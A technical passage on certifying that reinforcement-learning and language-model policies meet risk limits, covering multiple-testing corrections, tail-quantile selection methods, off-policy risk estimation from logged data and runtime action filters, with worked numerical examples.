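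In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on public leaderboards for language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Luck contributed an estimated 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. To check their correction, they ranked entries on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A correction like this improves the estimate, but it does not cap the probability of deploying a policy that breaks the limit.

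### Bonferroni and Holm

In the example, an exact binomial test of a single policy at δ = 5% allows four failures in 100 episodes. A policy whose true failure rate is just above 10% passes this test 2.4% of the time. With 20 such policies, at least one passes 38% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ in the way already described for repeated tests. Each of K tests runs at δ/K, so the error probabilities add up to at most δ. With 20 policies, each test runs at 0.25%, and a policy passes only if it has at most two failures. If all 20 have a true failure rate of 12%, the chance that at least one passes is 0.6%. If all are just above 10%, the chance is 3.8%.

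The correction also rejects good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 2% fails the test 32% of the time because it has three or more failures in 100 episodes. With 150 episodes per policy, the test allows up to five failures, and the same policy fails only 8% of the time.

Holm's step-down procedure accepts everything that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more. It works with p-values. For a policy with k failures in n episodes, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The procedure is:

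1. Sort the policies from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, up to δ for the last.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and certify the policies before it.

To see why this is valid, suppose B of the K policies break the limit. Before Holm certifies its first bad policy, it can have certified at most the K − B good ones, so the threshold is at most δ/B. The probability that any of the B bad policies has a p-value of δ/B or less is at most B × δ/B = δ. Neither this argument nor Bonferroni's requires the candidates' results to be independent, so a developer can test all of them on the same prompts or the same simulated buildings.

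Holm helps most when many candidates pass. In the 20-policy example, it allows three failures instead of two only after 14 other policies have passed. Holm can still change the final choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares rules for evaluating language models and requires each rule to keep a certain kind of error below 2.5%. One rule failed under Bonferroni but passed under Holm, and was then selected in all four sets of candidates.

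### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned these corrections into a general recipe for calibrating trained models. For a pool of policies, it has four steps:

1. Fix the candidates, the risk limit and δ before looking at the test data.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit, and compute a valid p-value.
3. Apply a procedure, such as Bonferroni or Holm, that keeps the probability of certifying any bad candidate at or below δ.
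4. Deploy any certified candidate. If there are none, abstain.

The developer can use any criterion in the last step, including results on the same test data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate meets the limit, so whichever one the developer picks does too. The procedure works for any risk measure that has a valid p-value. *StreamLTT* (2026), for example, uses p-values that remain valid for a stream of dependent data and keeps the same correction for multiple candidates.

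The choice of p-value can matter more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm. The algorithm in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

p = exp(−2n × (limit − observed risk)²)

when the observed risk is below the limit. With a limit of 10% and 100 episodes, a policy with no failures at all has a p-value of 13.5%, so nothing could pass even without a correction. With 20 candidates, a policy with no failures would need 300 episodes, compared with 57 under the exact binomial test. The same algorithm also allows the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend for bounded losses and which is often much smaller.

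A weaker goal is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of certified policies that break the limit. This certifies more candidates, but Shihab and colleagues point out that it does not ensure that the single policy a developer deploys stays within the limit. If one of 20 certified policies breaks the limit, it may well be the one with the highest return, because riskier policies often have higher returns.

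When a policy must meet several limits at once, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, take the largest of its p-values as the combined p-value. This requires no further division of δ, because a policy that breaks a limit can pass only if the test of that limit errs. In their simulation of a wireless network with limits on the delays of two classes of traffic, a procedure that tested only the first limit selected settings that broke the second in 83% of runs, and one that tested only the second selected settings that broke the first in 87%.

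### Ordering and nominating with separate data

Developers can avoid dividing δ if they know beforehand which candidates are most promising. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the candidates in a set order, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. A bad candidate can pass only if the first bad one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, each policy could then have up to four failures and still pass, instead of two, and a policy with a true failure rate of 2% would pass its own test 95% of the time instead of 68%. But if a bad policy comes first, testing usually ends before it reaches the good ones.

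The order in which candidates are tested must not depend on the test data, so Pareto Testing chooses it using a separate part of the data. It first discards candidates that are worse than another on all objectives, then sorts the rest by their apparent reliability and runs fixed-sequence testing in that order on the remaining data.

A simpler variant uses the first part of the data to nominate a single candidate. With 2,000 episodes available, a developer could run all 20 policies for 100 episodes each and apply a Bonferroni correction, but a policy with a true failure rate of 7% would then pass only 2.6% of the time. If the developer instead runs each policy for 50 episodes, picks one, and uses the other 1,000 episodes to test it at the full δ, a chosen policy with the same failure rate passes about 96% of the time. The single-candidate approach is better when the true risks are close to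 the limit. However, the nomination rests on little data, and there is no second candidate if the first one fails.

### COPS and StepCOPS

So far, the limit has been fixed in advance, but a developer may instead want to find the candidate with the best guaranteed tail. Shihab and colleagues propose two methods for doing this with quality scores, where low values are bad.

The first, exact COPS, uses the exact order-statistic rule at level δ/K to compute a lower bound on the 10% quantile of each candidate's score, then selects the candidate with the highest bound. With 24 candidates and 2,500 test prompts, each candidate's bound is its 208th lowest score, or about the 8.3rd percentile. All 24 bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, so the selected candidate's bound is valid too.

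StepCOPS uses two separate samples:

1. On 4,000 proposal prompts, set a floor for each candidate at the 7.5th percentile of its scores.
2. On 2,500 new certification prompts, count the scores below each floor.
3. Compute the p-value of each count under the hypothesis that at least 10% of the candidate's scores lie below its floor.
4. Apply Holm's procedure.
5. Deploy the certified candidate with the highest floor. Abstain if no floor passes or the highest is below a preset minimum.

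The proposed floors can be arbitrary because they are tested on new data. In one worked example, the tenth-smallest p-value was 0.0029, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0021 but below Holm's 0.0033. That candidate had the highest certified floor, so using Holm instead of Bonferroni changed the selection.

The main experiment used the 24 configurations from the earlier comparison of quantile bounds, which combine six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters with two system prompts and two decoding settings. The prompts came from 11 benchmarks covering safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and factual accuracy, with equal weight on each domain. Three language models rated each response, and its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was the median rating minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest. Each of the 500 trials drew new proposal and certification samples, and Shihab and colleagues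 used 30,000 further prompts to estimate the true quantiles. In the table, the matched Bonferroni method uses the same proposed floors as StepCOPS.

| Selection rule | Mean score | True 10% quantile | Stated floor | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 82.4 | 49.6 | none | 0% |
| Highest plug-in VaR | 79.1 | 60.7 | 62.6 (not valid) | 0% |
| Highest plug-in CVaR | 78.4 | 61.2 | none | 0% |
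| Exact COPS | 78.0 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 0% |
| Matched Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 2.4% |
| Best possible tail | 77.9 | 65.7 | none | 0% |

Selecting by mean gave by far the worst tail, and the configuration with the highest mean ranked 18th of 24 on the 10% quantile. Compared with selecting by mean, StepCOPS had a mean score 3.8 points lower but scored 15.5 points higher in the tail. The plug-in rules, which select the best sample estimate without a confidence bound, also found good tails. However, plug-in VaR overestimated the quantile of its selected configuration by 1.9 points, as expected from the winner's curse. The StepCOPS floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, against a target of 95%.

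However, some of these results do not fit the procedure. The 7.5th percentile of 4,000 scores is a very cautious estimate of the 10% quantile, because the true share of scores below it has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. A floor would be invalid only if the estimate were off by about six standard errors, so almost all the floors should be valid before any test. Bonferroni should also certify about 21 of the 24 floors, but the reported average is 7.4. Exact COPS uses roughly the 8.3rd percentile, so it should usually give higher floors than StepCOPS, but its reported floors are lower.

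The theorem does not depend on these numbers. The gap between selecting by mean and selecting by tail is also less affected, since it does not involve the certification step. But the reported advantage of StepCOPS over exact COPS needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. For now, exact COPS seems the better default because it needs no proposal sample and gives a bound for every candidate.

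Choosing by a tail bound can also select a worse candidate when data are scarce. In an earlier pilot with six configurations and 150 calibration prompts, exact COPS selected a configuration with a 10% quantile of 0.30 on held-out prompts, while selection by mean picked one with 0.65. COPS gave a bound of 0.30, which was consistent with the held-out result, but a valid bound on the selected candidate does not imply that it is the best candidate. With so few prompts, each bound was based on the seventh-lowest score.

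### Judge scores as proxies

The certificate covers the judges' scores, which are a proxy for the quality or harm of a response. Shihab and colleagues checked these scores against the benchmarks' own labels. The three-judge score agreed with the labels 90% of the time, averaged over the five domains. Agreement was lowest on factual accuracy and truthfulness, at about 88%. The three-judge score passed 5.3% of responses labelled as failures, compared with 8.7% to 11.0% for the individual judges.

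The score was wrong more often when judges disagreed. It was wrong for 18.7% of the responses where their ratings differed by more than 25 points (12.4% of all responses), compared with 6.2% of the rest. It is therefore sensible for the score to include a penalty for disagreement.

The judges' ratings also depended on wording. Paraphrasing a refusal changed one judge's rating by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases, although the paraphrases passed automatic checks for unchanged meaning. The combined score changed that much in 8.9% of cases. An optimiser that searches over many prompts or checkpoints could exploit this sensitivity, and a larger test set would not reveal the problem because the same judges score the test.

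Two models that were not used in the selection gave the selected configuration a 10% quantile of 63.8 instead of 65.1. The certified floor was below their quantile in 94.8% of trials. This suggests that the result depends little on the choice of judges, but models trained on similar data may make the same errors. None of these checks used new human ratings.

A developer who knows the judges' error rate can allow for it. Suppose the score overstates true quality by more than 5 points in at most 3% of responses. Then the 7% quantile of the score, minus 5 points, is a lower bound on the 10% quantile of true quality, because the badly judged responses can account for up to 3 percentage points of the 10% tail. The developer would certify the 7% quantile of the score and estimate the 3% from human ratings, with a separate confidence bound that has its own share of δ. If the score overstates quality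 by more than 5 points in 10% of responses or more, this method gives no bound.

### The best mean among certified candidates

Once several candidates meet the limit, it makes sense to deploy the one with the highest mean return, which is often not the one with the best tail. Learn Then Test allows this choice without further correction because its guarantee covers the whole certified set. The chosen candidate's estimated mean is still biased upward, so a developer who wants to report it should measure it again on new data.

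In the language-model experiment, a rule of this kind chose the candidate with the highest mean among those that passed tests against a preset failure threshold. Its choices had a mean of 80.0 and a 10% quantile of 62.4, both between the values for selection by mean and for StepCOPS. It abstained in 4.8% of trials. In a separate study on recorded robot data, selecting the highest mean above a certified floor recovered 70% of the return lost under exact COPS.

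Exact COPS's bounds all hold simultaneously, so a developer can look at the list of means and floors before deciding how much tail quality to give up for a better average. Learn Then Test tests candidates against one limit, and changing that limit after seeing the results would invalidate the p-values unless the procedure had accounted for the other limits in advance.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same selection rule to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, such as a warehouse robot among machines from other manufacturers. The algorithm starts with recorded episodes, a set of finished candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. It uses part of the data to model the environment and identify the teammates. On the rest, it estimates how well each candidate satisfies each constraint and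 computes a lower confidence bound. Among the candidates whose bounds meet every constraint, it returns the one with the highest estimated return, or "No Solution" if there are none.

To account for the number of candidates, ℓ, the algorithm computes each bound at δ/ℓ, which is the Bonferroni correction. It does not need to divide δ by the number of constraints, for the same reason that a combined p-value needs no such correction.

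The bounds themselves are the weaker part. One version uses Student's t, which is only approximate. The other uses a Bernstein inequality that requires nonnegative estimates, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to them. Their proof that the constant is large enough assumes that the weights on recorded episodes never exceed 1. But these weights are ratios of action probabilities, which exceed 1 whenever the new policy gives an action a higher probability than the old one did. If a bound is invalid for a single candidate, dividing δ by ℓ does not make it valid.

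In the experiments, the algorithm rarely or never returned a bad policy. On Chain World, a coordination game with three agents, it never chose an unreliable policy, while a baseline that picked the policy with the highest estimated return did so in 10% to 25% of runs. Zero errors on 60 datasets of each size imply an error rate of at most 4.9% at 95% confidence, well below the permitted 15%. On a two-player version of blackjack, the t-based variant of the algorithm occasionally returned a bad policy when the dataset was very small.

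The algorithm often abstained. On blackjack, it needed at least 5,000 recorded episodes before it returned any policies. On a foraging task, the t-based version returned a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes. Each experiment had only four candidates, so the correction for the number of candidates was small, and most of the abstentions probably came from noisy estimates.

### How much data a larger pool needs

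The number of test episodes per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the pool size. With a limit of 10% and δ = 5%, a policy with no failures needs 29 episodes if it is the only candidate, 57 if there are 20 and 88 if there are 500. The next table shows how many failures a Bonferroni-corrected exact test allows. The figures for pools of 20 or more follow from the order statistics that Shihab and colleagues computed.

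| Test episodes per candidate | 1 candidate | 20 candidates | 100 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 500 | 38 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 73 | 69 | 66 |

When each candidate is tested on 500 episodes, going from 20 to 500 candidates lowers the number of allowed failures only from 31 to 26. With 100 episodes each, the number drops from two to zero, so a large pool is useful only with a reasonably large test set.

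The total number of episodes grows much faster, because every candidate has to be tested. Testing 20 policies for 500 episodes each takes 10,000 episodes, and testing 500 policies takes 250,000. Candidate language models can be tested on the same prompts, but each must generate its own responses. One certification run of StepCOPS needs 60,000 responses and 180,000 judge ratings. Using training data to discard weak candidates therefore saves money and preserves statistical power.

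### When nothing passes

If no candidate passes, the safe response is to keep the old policy or decline to act. Deploying the candidate that came closest would defeat the purpose of the test, since that candidate is the most likely to have scored well by chance.

Abstention rates are hard to compare between methods. Exact COPS never abstained in the language-model experiment because it returns the highest bound, however low, whereas StepCOPS had a preset minimum. StepCOPS's reported abstention rate fell from 18.4% with 500 certification prompts to 2.4% with 2,500 and 1.0% with 5,000. Proposing floors at the 9th percentile instead of the 7.5th raised abstention to 12.6% of trials and increased the certified floor by only 0.6 points.

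What to do next depends on why the candidates failed. In the 20-policy example, a policy with three failures in 100 episodes may well be good enough and probably needs only a larger test. A policy with 20 failures almost certainly breaks the limit, so more testing would be a waste. If all the candidates fail about that often, the developer has to train better ones.

Adding episodes until a p-value falls below its threshold is not valid. Farzaneh and Simeone note that a developer who keeps checking after each new observation will eventually certify a bad policy by chance. Dividing δ among rounds planned in advance avoids this problem, as it does for repeated tests. E-values also avoid it because they measure evidence in a way that permits continuous checking.

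An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the policy breaks the limit. For a failure limit of 10%, one can start at 1 and multiply by 1.05 after each successful episode and by 0.55 after each failure. If the true failure rate is 10% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1. The probability that the running product ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often the developer checks it. With 20 candidates, the threshold becomes 20/0.05 = 400. A policy with a true failure rate of 2% takes about 170 episodes on average to reach it. The fixed test with 150 episodes passed the same policy 92% of the time, so being able to continue after an inconclusive result adds few episodes in this case.

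## Estimating risk from logged data

Most of the tests so far require the developer to run the candidate policy. Sometimes that is unacceptable before approval, for instance when the policy will set insulin doses for patients. The developer then has only logs of episodes in which an older policy made the decisions, and must estimate from them what costs the new policy would have incurred.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

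Importance weighting counts a logged episode more heavily if the new policy was more likely than the old one to produce it. The weight of an episode is

w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of it).

The probabilities of the starting state and the transitions are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the developer does not need a model of the environment.

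Suppose the delivery robot makes a single decision per episode, whether to take a corner fast or slowly. The old policy goes fast 20% of the time and the new one 60%, so fast episodes have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and slow ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Logged action | Episodes | Weight | Episodes with cost 50 | Episodes with cost 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Slow | 800 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 |

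Under the old policy, 2.8% of episodes had a cost of 50 and 0.5% had a cost of 200. For the new policy, the estimated shares are (20 × 3 + 8 × 0.5)/1,000 = 6.4% and (5 × 3)/1,000 = 1.5%. The CVaR of the worst 10% rises from 24 to 62, and the VaR of the worst 5% rises from 0 to 50.

Earlier methods mostly multiplied each return by its weight, which gives only the mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to the whole distribution. For costs, their estimate of the probability that an episode costs at most x is

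F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Cᵢ ≤ x}

where 1{Cᵢ ≤ x} is 1 if episode i cost at most x and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased for every x, but the quantiles and CVaR computed from it can be biased. The paper's formula for CVaR also counts the full weight of the episodes at the quantile. For the robot's worst 5%, it would give 124 instead of the correct 95, so the developer should split the probability at the boundary, as with ordinary samples.

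The DKW band does not apply here because the steps of F̂ have unequal heights and need not add up to 1. Chandak and colleagues choose a set of cost levels and treat F̂ at each level as an average of w × 1{C ≤ x}. They compute a confidence interval for each average, dividing δ among the levels, and bound the cumulative distribution between levels using the fact that it never decreases. As with the earlier bands, the least favourable distribution inside this one gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, VaR and CVaR.

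The method needs independent episodes, bounded returns and the exact probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. It also needs overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of taking every action the new one might take. The method allows hidden variables in the environment, and it allows the old policy to have used information that the new one will not see, as long as the logs contain the resulting action probabilities. Exact probabilities are realistic when software chose the actions, but for logs of doctors' decisions the developer would have to estimate them.

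Deployment may also differ from the period the logs cover. If the new policy's cumulative distribution shifts by at most ε at any point, widening the band by ε restores the guarantee, but the size of ε cannot be determined from the logs. With costs of up to 200, allowing for a shift of 0.02 raises the bound on the CVaR of the worst 10% by as much as 0.02 × 200/0.10 = 40.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a navigation task with hidden state. Its bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a specialised method, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data. Bounds on CVaR shrank more slowly than bounds on the median. Bootstrap intervals were much tighter but had no guaranteed coverage. When users' interests drifted quickly, bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the future distribution.

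### One error bound for many risk measures

In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) study contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per episode. They bound the largest gap ε between the estimated and true cumulative distributions, then use it to bound the error in each Lipschitz risk measure. A measure is L-Lipschitz if a gap of ε changes it by at most L × ε. For costs between 0 and D, L is D for the mean and D/α for CVaR. VaR has no such constant, because a small change in the distribution can make it jump.

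If no weight exceeds w_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε ≤ √(8 w_max² ln(4/δ)/n).

For the robot, w_max is 3 and L for the CVaR of the worst 10% is 2,000. At δ = 5%, limiting the error in CVaR to 20 would take about 3.2 million logged episodes. It would take about 710,000 under a second version of the bound, which uses the mean squared weight (2 here).

A developer interested only in CVaR can do better by applying the earlier fixed-threshold bound to the weighted excess, w × (C − t)⁺. With t = 50, 10,000 logged episodes and the frequencies above, the bound is 128. Running the new policy for 10,000 episodes with the same frequencies would give a bound of 91. The margin is three times as large with logged data because the largest weight is 3.

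### Why long episodes are difficult

Weights multiply over the steps of an episode. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take the logged action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. In a sample of 1,000 episodes, one such episode would add 3.3 to an estimated probability.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, with two possible actions at each step. The old policy chooses between them with equal probability, and the new one takes the first with probability 75%. A typical logged episode contains ten of each action and has an importance weight of only 0.06. Episodes with at least 15 first actions make up 2% of the logs but carry 62% of the expected total weight, so the estimate depends largely on about 21 of every 1,000 episodes. The mean squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, so 1,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 11 or 12 episodes from the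 new policy. With 100 steps, the mean squared weight is about five billion.

When the new policy is deterministic, an episode gets zero weight if the old policy chose a different action at even one step. If the two policies agree 90% of the time at each step, only 12% of 20-step episodes are usable.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when n is large, any CVaR estimator has a worst-case error at least proportional to (D/α) √(mean squared weight/n). An estimator can therefore do better only on problems with favourable structure, such as costs that a model can predict.

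### Reducing noise at the price of bias

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights. In the 20-step example, a cap of 10 removes 41% of the expected total weight, all of it from episodes that resemble the new policy's behaviour. The direction of the bias depends on which probability the developer estimates. If they estimate the chance that the cost exceeds x, the missing weight makes them underestimate how often high costs occur. If they estimate the chance that the cost is at most x and subtract it from 1, the missing weight is treated as episodes with the maximum cost. This is safe but useless here, because the missing 41% exceeds the worst 10%, so that entire tail is assigned the maximum cost.

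For a cost limit, directly estimating the chance of exceeding each cost is usually less noisy, since only high-cost episodes contribute. In 2022 experiments by Huang and colleagues, this method gave a far more accurate CVaR on Cliffwalk, a task in which an agent has to avoid a costly cliff.

Another remedy is to divide by the total weight instead of by n. This keeps the estimated probabilities between 0 and 1, but biases estimates from small samples toward the old policy. With one logged episode, the estimate is that episode's cost, whatever its weight. The division also makes each episode's contribution depend on all the others. Shihab and colleagues point out that this can break the independence that exact bounds require, unless the normalising constant comes from separate data.

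Fitted value models avoid weights altogether. In fitted Q evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, the developer starts with an arbitrary prediction Q of future cost and repeats two steps:

1. For each logged transition, set the target to the observed cost plus γ times Q for the next state and the action that the new policy would take there.
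2. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression.

After many rounds, the average of Q over the starting states estimates the new policy's mean cost. The method does not need the old policy's action probabilities, and in a racing game with images as input it was much more accurate than weighted and doubly robust estimates. Its bias comes from regression errors, which feed into the next round's targets, and from states and actions that are rare in the logs. The error bound of Le and colleagues contains the factor √γ/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is about 995 for γ = 0.99. The bound also includes an approximation error that developers generally cannot estimate, so they cannot use it as a certificate.

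In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the whole return distribution from logged data and show that this requires no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. They also report more precise estimates of the mean. A distributional model can still be wrong about actions that were rare in the logged data.

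Doubly robust estimators combine a model with weights. For a single decision, the estimate of F(x) is the average over logged episodes of

G(x | s, new policy) + w × (1{C ≤ x} − G(x | s, a))

where G is the model's predicted probability that the cost is at most x. The second term corrects the model's errors. With the right weights, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, and an accurate model reduces the noise because the corrections are small. The resulting curve may decrease in places or leave the range from 0 to 1, and repairing it introduces some bias.

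The 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues extends the estimator to many steps. On Cliffwalk and a glucose simulator, both with 200 steps, it was more accurate than weighting alone, although the model alone was sometimes better with very little data. The guaranteed accuracy is much weaker than the accuracy in these experiments. The bound on ε is w_max^H × √((72/n) ln(8√n/δ)), where w_max is now the largest weight for a single step and H is the number of steps. With 20 steps and a w_max of 1.5, about 13 billion episodes are needed to bring the bound below 1, the largest possible gap between two cumulative distributions. The bound allows for the worst possible model, so it is a poor guide to typical accuracy, but a certificate would have to rely on this bound or a similar one.

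### Choosing a policy pessimistically

A search over many policies tends to favour those whose risk the logs happen to understate. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, counter this by subtracting an allowance for error from each policy's estimated performance. They choose the policy with the highest value of

estimated performance − L × R(policy)

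where R bounds the error in the policy's reward distribution and holds for all policies in the class at once. R grows when the old policy rarely took the new policy's actions. It also includes r, the share of logged situations in which the old policy could never have taken the new policy's action.

The algorithm can assign the worst possible outcome to those situations, so a policy with gaps in its coverage gets a finite score, whereas earlier work gave it an infinite penalty. The allowance is still large for tail measures. If outcomes range from 0 to 200 and the tail is the worst 10%, r = 5% alone subtracts (200 / 0.10) × 0.05 = 100.

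If all the error bounds hold, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 2L × R(best policy). Poor coverage of the other policies does not loosen this bound. Wan and colleagues also analyse a doubly robust version, in which the model's error in the uncovered situations replaces r. The logs contain no data on that error, so a developer cannot compute this version of the allowance without a further assumption.

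Their theory covers single decisions with known action probabilities. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees over several steps for CVaR and related measures, both static and nested. It measures coverage by comparing how often the best policy and the old one take each action in each state at each step. If both policies pass the same corners and differ only in speed, this ratio can be 1.5 at every step even though the weight of a whole episode reaches 3,325. The guarantees require the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. They limit how far the learned policy's risk is from the best achievable risk, so the policy can still break a fixed limit.

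### Actions that the old policy never took

No estimator can make up for a complete lack of overlap. Shihab and colleagues prove this with two worlds that contain a single decision. The old policy always takes action A, which earns 0 in both worlds. The new policy always takes action B, which earns −1 in one world and +1 in the other. The logs are identical, so any procedure that uses only the logs gives the same lower bound in both worlds. That bound must be at most −1 to be valid in the first world. If −1 is the lowest possible reward, the developer already knew this. If rewards have no known minimum, no finite bound is valid.

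If a robot has never used a building's freight lift, its developer cannot use logged trips by the stairs, even a million of them, to certify a policy that takes the lift. A neural network would still predict a cost for the lift, but the prediction would depend on how the network generalises from other actions. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a trustworthy simulator or a supervised trial, or can keep the new policy close to the one that produced the logs by limiting the likelihood ratio between them.

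### From a certified score to the actual return

When episodes are long, a developer may give up on weighting the whole distribution and certify a score instead. Shihab and colleagues did this in a control study on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. They used seven datasets and trained 20 candidate policies on each. A candidate's score for a logged episode was

V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ × (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

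where Q and V are fitted predictions of the candidate's future return, rₜ is the reward, and wₜ is the weight up to step t, clipped at 10. An order statistic of 500 scores, corrected for the number of candidates, then gives a lower bound on the 10% quantile of each candidate's scores.

That bound can be valid and still exceed the 10% quantile of the candidate's returns. With correct weights and no clipping, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the average return, but the scores need not vary as much as the returns do. Suppose the robot always starts in the same place and its costs depend only on its own random choices. With exact predictions, every correction in the sum is zero, so every episode has a score of −8, the mean return if reward is minus cost. The CVaR computed from the scores would then be 8, although the policy's actual CVaR is 80. Shihab and colleagues deliberately produced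 this failure in a simulator. The scores had a standard deviation of zero, and their 10% quantile was 92 points above that of the returns.

To see how often a score was conservative, they ran the candidates in the simulator and compared the return's 10% quantile with the score's for all 140 combinations of candidate and task. The gap in the table is the first quantile minus the second, so a positive gap means the score was conservative.

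| Score | Conservative | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from fitted Q evaluation | 61.4% | +31 |
| Clipped doubly robust | 76.4% | +84 |
| 10% quantile from a fitted distribution | 89.3% | +117 |
| Pessimistic distributional score | 93.6% | +143 |

The clipped score was too optimistic for 33 of the 140 combinations, and the pessimistic score was too optimistic for nine. A 95% certificate on the score does not protect against these errors, because its failure probability covers only sampling error in the logged episodes. More logged episodes would tighten the bound on the score but would not close the gap between the score and the return.

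Tighter clipping made the scores more conservative, with 84% conservative at a cap of 2 and 65% with no cap. Shihab and colleagues attribute this partly to the old policies, whose worst episodes were worse than those of candidates that improved on them. Clipping would probably make scores less conservative for a candidate more dangerous than the old policy, which is the kind a filter most needs to catch. Randomness also affects the scores, and in a separate comparison with very noisy dynamics, the average gap was −131 for the clipped score and −22 for the fitted distribution.

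The scores still seemed useful for ranking candidates. Selecting the candidate with the highest certified score gave an average 10% quantile of 3,293 across the seven tasks, compared with 2,490 when selecting by estimated mean return, though mean return was 9% lower. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the figures for selection by mean look inconsistent on three tasks. On those tasks, the reported 10% quantile is about four standard deviations below the mean, but in any distribution at most about 6% of outcomes can be that far below.

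Setting aside logs for the test also reduces the training data. On five of the tasks, holding back 500 episodes removed a third of the data on average and lowered the candidates' mean return by 2.1%.

### Penalties trained on the same logs

Penalty-based training has the same problem when only logs are available. Le and colleagues' algorithm estimates the constraint cost with fitted Q evaluation, uses that estimate to adjust its multiplier λ, and returns a mixture of the policies it has trained. In the racing game, they used about 1,500 recorded episodes and set limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The mixture satisfied both limits after several rounds.

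Le and colleagues could check whether the policy met the limit by driving the car in the simulator. With logs alone, the estimate used to set λ is also the only evidence that the policy meets the limit. If fitted Q evaluation underestimates the harm of some action, λ stays too low, as it does with an optimistic critic, and the estimated harm stays within the limit, so the algorithm cannot detect the error.

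A weighted test on held-out logs can reveal a candidate policy's risk if the old policy took the relevant actions often enough and the episodes are short. Otherwise, the developer can use the logs to shortlist candidates but needs a supervised trial before approving one.

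## Filtering actions while the policy runs

A test of a whole policy can only accept or reject it, so it will reject a policy that is good in most situations but dangerous in a few. A filter on individual actions can keep such a policy in use. At each step the policy proposes an action, a learned critic estimates its risk, and the filter either allows the action or changes it. This gives weaker evidence of safety, because the filter may make hundreds of decisions per episode and each depends on a model's estimate instead of a certificate.

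### Resampling, replacing and projecting

The simplest filter draws actions from the policy until the critic scores one below a threshold. SQRL (Srinivasan et al., 2020) combines this rule with a multiplier. If a share q of the policy's actions score below the threshold, the filter needs 1/q draws on average. A deterministic policy returns the same action on every draw in a given state, so it needs a different filter.

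Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace risky actions. Their critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation through the recursion

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. If the proposed action scores above a threshold ε, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. The recovery policy learns to minimise Q, while the task policy learns only from the reward.

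When actions are continuous, such as speeds or forces, the filter can instead make the smallest change that meets the constraint. For a proposed action u⁰ and one linear constraint g·u ≥ b, the nearest acceptable action is

u* = u⁰ + (b − g·u⁰)⁺ × g/‖g‖².

Suppose a wall lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the robot may approach it at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The policy proposes the velocity (1, 0.5), which would move the robot toward the wall at 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 metre per second. Here g = (−0.6, −0.8) and b = −0.5, so the shortfall is 0.5. The corrected velocity is (0.7, 0.1), which keeps the same speed along the wall.

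The constraint often comes from a control barrier function, a score h that is positive in safe states. The filter requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − η) times its current value. If h is the distance to a wall and η is 0.1, a robot two metres away may move at most 20 cm closer in one step, and a robot one metre away at most 10 cm.

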